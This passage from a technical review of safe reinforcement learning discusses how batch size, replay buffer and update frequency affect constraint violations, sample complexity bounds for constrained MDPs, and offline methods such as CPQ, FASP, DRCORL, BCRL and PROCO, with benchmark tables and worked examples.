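Kim and Oh varied three settings of off-policy TRC on a point-robot navigation task, one at a time. By default, the agent collects 1,000 steps per round, the learner draws a batch of 5,000, and the buffer holds 50,000. Each row of the table averages five training runs.

| Setting | Reward | Violations per 1,000 steps | Total violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 14.6 | 0.7 | 45,238 |
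| Batch of 2,000 | 17.1 | 2.4 | 85,211 |
| Batch of 10,000 | 14.6 | 0.7 | 27,951 |
| 500 new steps per round | 15.3 | 1.6 | 42,945 |
| 2,000 new steps per round | 13.9 | 0.6 | 39,407 |
| Buffer of 20,000 | 14.9 | 1.7 | 52,788 |
| Buffer of 100,000 | 15.1 | 0.8 | 45,731 |

Batch size had the largest effect. Reducing it from 5,000 to 2,000 raised the reward by 17% but nearly doubled the total violations. Increasing it to 10,000 cut violations by 38% with almost no change in reward. Kim and Oh explain that a larger batch gives a more accurate direction for each policy update, so the agent can lower its cost sooner.

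The violation rates support this, if they describe the policies near the end of training. At 0.7 violations per 1,000 steps, an agent would need about 65 million steps to reach 45,000 violations, far more than such runs normally take. Most of the violations must therefore have happened early, when the policy was still unsafe.

A larger batch also means more reuse, but violations followed batch size much more closely than the number of times the learner reused each transition. Once the buffer is full, a batch of 10,000 per 1,000 new steps and a batch of 5,000 per 500 new steps both draw each transition 10 times on average, yet the first led to about 28,000 violations and the second to about 43,000. A batch of 2,000 per 1,000 new steps draws each transition twice and led to 85,000 violations, while a batch of 5,000 per 2,000 new steps draws each one 2.5 times and led to 39,000.

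Collecting more new steps per round lowered both the reward and the final violation rate. Off-policy TRC measures the current policy's cost from these new steps alone, so a longer round gives a more accurate measurement but allows fewer updates. Total violations were highest at the middle of the three settings, although Kim and Oh say that they also fall as the rounds get longer.

Buffer lengths of 50,000 and 100,000 gave similar results. The agent had 17% more violations with the shortest buffer than with the default, so discarding old data early did not make it safer. This result is useful because few studies vary the buffer, but it covers only one task and one method, which shrinks its policy updates when the stored data are out of date. SAC-Lag does not make this adjustment, and its buffer is typically ten times as long as the longest one tested.

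### The price of meeting a limit exactly

These experiments can't separate weaknesses in the algorithms from difficulty that any algorithm would face. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs* (Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári, 2022) examines that shared difficulty for a CMDP with a finite number of states *S* and actions *A*. It studies how many samples a learner needs, in the worst case, to find a policy whose total reward is within ε of that of the best policy that meets the limit.

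They considered two versions of the problem. Under *relaxed feasibility*, the policy may break the limit by up to ε. Under *strict feasibility*, it may not break it at all. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the numbers of samples are

$$N_{\text{relaxed}}\approx\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2},\qquad N_{\text{strict}}\approx\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^5\,\zeta^2\,\varepsilon^2}.$$

The first formula is the same as for a problem with no safety limit, so a limit that the policy may break slightly adds almost nothing to the data needed in the worst case. The second formula, for the strict version, has an extra factor of $1/((1-\gamma)^2\zeta^2)$. Vaswani and colleagues also proved a matching lower bound for the strict version, so no algorithm can avoid this factor on the hardest problems.

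The *Slater constant* ζ measures how much room the limit leaves. Vaswani and colleagues write the constraint as a value the policy must exceed. If the constraint is instead written as a limit *d* on cost, ζ is *d* minus the lowest expected cost any policy can achieve. For example, if the limit is 2.5 and the safest policy has an expected cost of 2, ζ is 0.5.

The extra factor comes from the safety margin that a strict limit requires. Suppose the learner's cost estimates could be wrong by Δ. To be sure of meeting the limit, it has to aim for a cost of *d* − Δ. One way to get there from the best policy is to follow the safest policy instead in a fraction Δ/ζ of episodes, which lowers the expected cost by Δ. With rewards between 0 and 1 per step, each such episode loses at most 1/(1 − γ) in reward, so

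$$\text{reward lost}\;\le\;\frac{\Delta}{\zeta\,(1-\gamma)} .$$

Keeping this loss below ε requires Δ to be at most ε(1 − γ)ζ. The number of samples needed grows with the inverse square of the permitted error, so reducing that error from ε to ε(1 − γ)ζ multiplies the number of samples needed by $1/((1-\gamma)\zeta)^2$.

If γ is 0.99, the discounted limit is 2.5 and the safest policy incurs no cost, then ζ is 2.5 and the factor is 1,600. Lowering the episode limit from 25 to 5 reduces the discounted limit to about 0.5 and raises the factor to 40,000. With the discounted limit at 2.5 and an ε of 1, out of a possible total reward of 100, the cost estimate must be accurate to within about 0.025, or 1% of the limit.

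That standard is hard to meet even by measuring cost directly. If episode costs vary as much as SAC-Lag's did on PointGoal1, measuring the average to within 0.25 (1% of a limit of 25) would take about 9,500 episodes of a single fixed policy, more than three times as many as in the whole training run.

Vaswani and colleagues analysed an algorithm that also reuses its data heavily. It draws the same number of samples for every action in every state and uses them to estimate a model of the environment. It then alternates between solving for the best policy and adjusting a multiplier. For strict feasibility, it first tightens the limit, which serves the same purpose as a pessimistic cost estimate. Every round uses the same samples, which does no harm because they cover all the actions equally.

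The proof assumes a simulator that the learner can query at any state and action, including dangerous ones, without anyone getting hurt. A robot's replay buffer covers only the states its past policies reached, and the robot has to enter a hazard to record what happens there. Even a buffer of a million transitions may contain hardly any useful samples of the action that determines whether the policy is safe.

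The assumption of a finite number of states is just as restrictive. In the PointGoal1 set-up that Liu and colleagues describe, the robot has 90 range readings for each kind of object. Even if the readings for one kind could each be only "near" or "far", there would be about $10^{27}$ combinations, and the bound would require samples of every one. Neural networks need only a few million steps because they generalise between similar states, which the bound doesn't account for. The proof also assumes that the learner solves its estimated model almost exactly, whereas SAC-Lag takes small gradient steps using estimates that may be biased. The formulas therefore can't predict how many steps SAC-Lag needs, though the argument about margins suggests that tight limits will require much more accurate cost estimates.

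*Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* extends the theory from discounted totals to long-run averages. Its 2025 lower bound for strict feasibility again contains $1/(\varepsilon^2\zeta^2)$, so a tight limit requires more data even without discounting. *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (2025) covers several limits at once, all of which the learner must tighten without making the problem impossible to solve.

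*Sample Complexity Bounds for Linear Constrained MDPs with a Generative Model* (2025) partly addresses larger problems by assuming that the environment is linear in a set of known features, so the learner doesn't have to treat every state separately. All three still rely on a simulator that can supply a sample for any state and action.

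## What changes when new data come rarely or never?

An agent that keeps collecting data finds out where its cost estimates are too low, because its policy steers it towards those places. If the policy changes only once a week, the agent can repeat a mistake many times before the learner corrects it. With a fixed dataset, the learner never gets the new data it needs to correct the mistake, so most methods try to keep the policy away from actions that the data do not cover. Several recent methods meet the cost limit on nearly all their benchmark tasks, but they can lose most of their reward when the data contain no violations.

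### How new data correct a cost estimate

Suppose a robot can cut a corner near a hazard or go around it, for the same reward. Cutting the corner has a true long-run cost of 6, but the critic estimates 1. Going around costs 3, and the critic has this right. The policy therefore cuts the corner, and the buffer records what happens. If training after each pass closes a tenth of the gap between the estimate and the true cost, the estimate after five passes is

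$$6-5\times 0.9^{5}\approx 3.05,$$

and the policy switches to going around. By then the robot has incurred 5 × 3 = 15 more cost than if it had gone around from the start.

Nobody has to know in advance where the error is, because the low estimate leads the robot to the corner. But the cost the error adds depends on how soon the learner updates the policy. If the robot passes the corner 1,000 times between updates, the error adds 3,000 to the cost instead of 15.

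### One policy update a week

Wu and colleagues tested CAL under such a delay on a real advertising platform, where a policy bids for slots on behalf of advertisers. Each advertiser sets a daily spending cap and a target return (sales revenue per unit spent). The policy maximises the advertisers' total payments while trying to meet every target.

For each slot, the policy's action is a weight between 0.5 and 1.5. The system divides the expected revenue by the target return and multiplies the result by this weight to get the bid. If the expected revenue is 6 and the target return is 3, a weight of 1 gives a bid of 2. A weight of 1.5 gives a bid of 3, which is more likely to win the slot but yields an expected return of 2 if the advertiser pays its full bid.

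The trial ran for four weeks and produced 204.8 million bidding records from 47,244 advertisers, with 51.2 million records each week. The learner could update the policy only once a week, using the accumulated data. The multiplier λ cannot respond until the next update, so a bad policy would keep bidding for the whole week. In the earlier example of a cost that swings between 15 and 35 around a limit of 25, each round would last a week. Even if the average cost over six weeks stayed within the limit, an advertiser who took part only in the worst week would still face a cost above it.

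Wu and colleagues rotated each advertiser among policies from different methods so that differences between advertisers would not favour any method. The table shows results from the last two weeks. CUP is the on-policy method in the comparison. The violation rate is how often returns missed their targets.

| Method | Week 3: payments | Week 3: violation rate | Week 4: payments | Week 4: violation rate |
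|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case SAC | 0 | 22.6% | 25.6 | 22.7% |
| SAC-PID | 29.7 | 23.1% | 58.2 | 23.1% |
| CVPO | 25.2 | 21.4% | 51.1 | 20.5% |
| CUP | 59.5 | 20.9% | 95.8 | 19.5% |
| CAL | 208.7 | 18.2% | 226.4 | 17.3% |

CAL had the highest payments and the lowest violation rate in both weeks, but it still missed more than one target in six. CUP, an on-policy method, came second on both measures, so reusing old data did not by itself give the other off-policy methods an advantage.

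The size of CAL's lead in payments is hard to judge because Wu and colleagues rescaled the figures for confidentiality. One value is exactly 0, which suggests that they subtracted the lowest figure from all of them. If so, the figures still show the order of the methods, but ratios between them are meaningless. This was also not quite the algorithm they tested on robots, because CAL compared a ratio of its two critics with the target return instead of comparing a cost estimate with a limit.

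CAL's conservative approach suits weekly updates because, as its margin shrinks, the policy can become less conservative from week to week without first going far over the cost limit.

### What a fixed dataset takes away

In *offline* reinforcement learning, the learner gets one dataset and cannot try out its policy. If no robot in the data ever cut the corner, the estimate of 1 can stay at 1 however long training lasts. Once someone deploys the policy, the robot incurs an extra cost of 3 on every pass.

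Several corrections that work with a growing buffer need new episodes from the current policy. OmniSafe's SAC-Lag uses them to set λ, SGPC to recentre its critic, the adaptive ensemble to decide which estimates to drop, and MICE to set the weight on its intrinsic cost. Stored episodes are a poor substitute because they reflect the costs of older policies. Rules for safer exploration have no effect if the agent collects no new data.

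Corrections that need only critics and stored transitions can still be used. A learner can take an upper bound from several cost critics, estimate the CVaR or limit how far the policy moves. It can also adjust λ from the critic's estimate, but it has no newly measured costs to check that estimate against. CAL's margin also loses part of its purpose. The critics may keep disagreeing about a rarely recorded action, which makes the policy too cautious, or they may share an error that goes undetected without new data.

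Researchers usually compare offline methods on DSRL, a collection of recorded data for simulated safety tasks. DSRL rescales reward so that the lowest episode total in the data becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. It divides cost by the limit, so a policy meets the limit if its cost score is at most 1. Researchers get these scores by running the trained policies in the simulator, which a designer with only a dataset could not do.

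### Making unfamiliar actions look costly

Xu, Zhan and Zhu introduced Constraints Penalized Q-learning (CPQ) in 2022. It assigns high costs to actions outside the data as well as to unsafe ones, and trains the reward critic only on actions whose estimated cost is acceptable. Guo, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Reward-Safety Balance in Offline Safe RL via Diffusion Regularization*, use a similar penalty to train their own cost critic:

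$$J(\psi)=\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal D}\Big[\big(Q_c(s,a)-y_c\big)^2\Big]-w\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal D,\;a\sim\pi}\big[Q_c(s,a)\big].$$

The first term is the usual squared error on recorded actions. The second, with strength *w*, rewards the critic for giving high cost estimates to the current policy's actions. Setting the derivative to zero for a single action gives

$$Q_c(s,a)=y_c+\frac{w}{2}\cdot\frac{\pi(a|s)}{\mu(a|s)},$$

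where μ is the policy that collected the data. With *w* at 0.1, the estimate rises by 0.05 for an action that both policies choose equally often, and by 0.5 for one that the current policy chooses ten times as often. If the data never contain the action, the formula has no upper limit, and only the network's tendency to give similar actions similar values holds the estimate down.

The increase also enters later targets and builds up, as any bootstrapped error does. Even a small penalty can therefore make a policy far too cautious, especially if the reward critic excludes actions with high estimated costs.

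Published results for CPQ show both excessive caution and violations of the cost limit, and they disagree. Guo and colleagues report a cost of 14.7 times the limit on the half-cheetah and no cost on the hopper. *Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* (Tao, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) reports 0.71 times the limit on the half-cheetah and 15.3 times the limit on the hopper. In both papers, CPQ's reward on the ant was about −1, worse than any episode in the data. Different settings may explain the conflict, but a designer could hardly predict from these figures which tasks CPQ would handle safely.

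FASP, a method by Tao and colleagues, tries to raise cost estimates more selectively. It first gives each recorded state-action pair a danger score, the largest discounted cost within the next *H* steps. With a discount factor of 0.95 and a threshold of 0.5, a cost of 1 also marks the preceding 13 steps as dangerous, since $0.95^{13}$ is about 0.51. A generative network then produces new state-action pairs, and FASP keeps those that a classifier labels unsafe or that look unlike the recorded data. Training raises the cost estimates for these pairs and lowers their reward estimates.

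On nine DSRL tasks, FASP had an average reward of 0.72 and an average cost of 0.08, compared with 0.16 and 2.70 for CPQ. Imitating the safe episodes in the data gave an average reward of 0.56 and an average cost of 0.81. The nine tasks involved running, circling or keeping to a speed limit, not navigating among hazards.

In a separate test that did include PointGoal2, FASP's reward and cost both fell as the look-ahead increased. With a look-ahead of one step, its reward was 0.97 and its cost was 4.5 times the permitted level. With 14 steps, the reward was 0.86 and the cost was 0.46 times the permitted level, and with 32 steps they were 0.29 and 0.03. An online learner could adjust the look-ahead after measuring its costs, but an offline learner has to choose it beforehand.

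### Staying close to recorded behaviour

DRCORL, a method by Guo and colleagues, also keeps the policy close to the data. It trains a *diffusion model*, a generative network that turns random noise into samples step by step, to imitate the recorded actions. It then trains a simpler policy to maximise reward minus a penalty for the policy's KL divergence from this model. Sampling from the diffusion model is slow, but the finished policy does not use it.

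Like CAL, DRCORL computes an upper bound on cost from an ensemble of cost critics. It compares this bound at the starting states with the cost limit. If the bound is well below the limit, the policy update uses only reward, and if it is well above, only cost. Near the limit, the update combines the reward and cost directions and removes any part of one that conflicts with the other. DRCORL has no multiplier that could drift, but it still needs an accurate bound to choose the correct update.

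The tests used four speed-limited DSRL tasks with a limit of 10. DRCORL met the limit on all of them, with these results:

| Task | Reward | Cost relative to limit |
|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Half-cheetah | 0.86 | 0.00 |
| Hopper | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| Walker2d | 0.74 | 0.30 |

Each of the six comparison methods exceeded the limit on at least one task. DRCORL also met limits of 20 and 30. The main ablations varied the limit and the strength of the pull towards the data, but not the size of the ensemble's margin, so they do not show how much the margin contributed.

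Guo and colleagues also prove a bound on how far the policy's cost can exceed that of the recorded behaviour, based on the divergence between the two. The bound is too loose to be much use in practice. With a maximum cost of 1 per step, γ at 0.99 and a divergence of just 0.001, it allows an extra discounted cost of about 450, although no policy's total discounted cost can exceed 100. If the recorded behaviour itself exceeded the cost limit, staying close to it would not ensure that the policy met the limit.

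### Asking only about recorded actions

A learner can avoid unsupported estimates by evaluating the critic only on actions in the data. Brahmanage and Kumar (2026) do this in *Beyond Hard Constraints* with a method called BCRL. Its cost critic estimates the *lowest* long-run cost achievable from each state, regardless of reward. To compute the critic's target, BCRL uses a second network that learns a value near the lowest cost among recorded actions, whereas SAC-Lag would draw the next action from the current policy. The second network's loss gives more weight to low costs. For example, if two equally common actions cost 2 and 8 and the weights are 0.9 and 0.1, the learned value is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 8 = 2.6.

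This still favours actions whose cost the critic underestimates. But every candidate action has at least one record in the data, so training can partly correct the estimate.

BCRL then gives the agent a budget *b* and permits only actions whose lowest long-run cost is within it. After each step the budget becomes

$$b'=V_c^{\min}(s')+\frac{b-Q_c^{\min}(s,a)}{\gamma},$$

where $Q_c^{\min}$ and $V_c^{\min}$ are the lowest achievable costs from an action and from a state. Take γ = 0.9, a budget of 5 and an action with a lowest cost of 3.2. The spare budget of 1.8 becomes 2.0 at the next step. If the robot lands in a state with a lowest cost of 2.5, its new budget is 4.5, and if it has bad luck and lands in one with a lowest cost of 6, the budget is 8.

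Simply subtracting the cost incurred so far would fail in the unlucky case. If the step cost nothing, the budget would be 5/0.9, or about 5.6, and no action would be permitted. BCRL's rule raises the budget after bad luck and lowers it after good luck to keep the *expected* cost within the limit.

Brahmanage and Kumar prove this for an exact critic and an agent that takes only permitted actions. In practice, the critic is learned and the agent can also take actions that aren't permitted. The learner pairs each recorded action with budgets that would permit it, then relies on the policy staying close to those examples.

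BCRL's average cost was within the limit on all 38 DSRL tasks. On the 21 tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, it had an average reward of 0.38 and an average cost of 0.57. Of the four comparison methods, a transformer trained to imitate episodes with a given reward and cost had the highest reward, 0.54, but its cost was 1.06. On PointButton1, BCRL's cost averaged 0.79 with a standard deviation of 2.10, so some results must have been well over the limit.

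Brahmanage and Kumar also trained BCRL on about two years of ship movements in the Singapore Strait, where trial and error would be unacceptable. The cost was 1 whenever a ship came within 555 metres of another. In simulated replays of the most congested traffic, BCRL had a close-encounter rate of 26%, compared with 30% for the human captains, and reached its destination in 88% of runs. One comparison method cut the rate to 11% but never reached its destination. The other ships followed their recorded paths, so the test does not show how real traffic would respond to the policy.

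### Data without violations

If a careful operator records no violations, every cost in the data is 0, and a cost critic can fit the data perfectly by predicting 0 everywhere. The critics in an ensemble would then all predict 0, so a safety margin based on the spread of their predictions would also be 0. Some recorded states may still be dangerous. For example, if the operator stops a robot just before a collision, the last state counts as safe even though the robot's momentum would have carried it into the obstacle.

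*Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (Xue, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) presents PROCO, a method that uses a written description of the constraint to supply information missing from the safe data. PROCO gives a large language model this description and the meaning of the state variables, and asks it to write a cost function that is stricter than the constraint. It also trains a model of the robot's dynamics on the safe data, then simulates short continuations from recorded states, adding random noise to the actions. It keeps the continuations that the cost function labels as violations and uses them to learn which recorded states lead to danger.

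A stricter cost function helps because the simulation then reaches a violation in fewer steps, before errors in the dynamics model build up. The reward critic and the policy still train only on real data.

Xue and colleagues removed all violations from the data for 17 Safety-Gymnasium tasks and added PROCO to three existing offline methods. The formal aim was zero cost, but they counted a policy as safe if its average cost per episode was at most 10, shown as 1 in the table.

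| Method | Alone: reward | Alone: cost | Alone: safe tasks | With PROCO: reward | With PROCO: cost | With PROCO: safe tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSPC | 0.38 | 6.99 | 2 | 0.19 | 1.44 | 8 |
| CAPS | 0.38 | 4.96 | 1 | 0.11 | 0.69 | 12 |
| FISOR | 0.50 | 10.70 | 0 | 0.14 | 0.60 | 15 |

PROCO made all three methods much safer, but each lost at least half its average reward. Imitating the violation-free data did not produce a safe policy on any of the 17 tasks, probably because small departures from the recorded actions led the agent into states that the data did not cover. A method that learns pessimistic cost estimates from the data had the highest average cost, at 12.55.

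Information about danger came mostly from the written description, but Xue and colleagues also kept 100 unsafe samples per task to check the generated cost function. The function had to label all of these samples as unsafe without mislabeling too much of the safe data. If it failed, the language model tried again. Safety was poor without these checks, and also when the language model did not have to make the function stricter than the constraint. Because the ablation removed the checks on safe and unsafe data together, it doesn't show how well PROCO would work without any unsafe samples.
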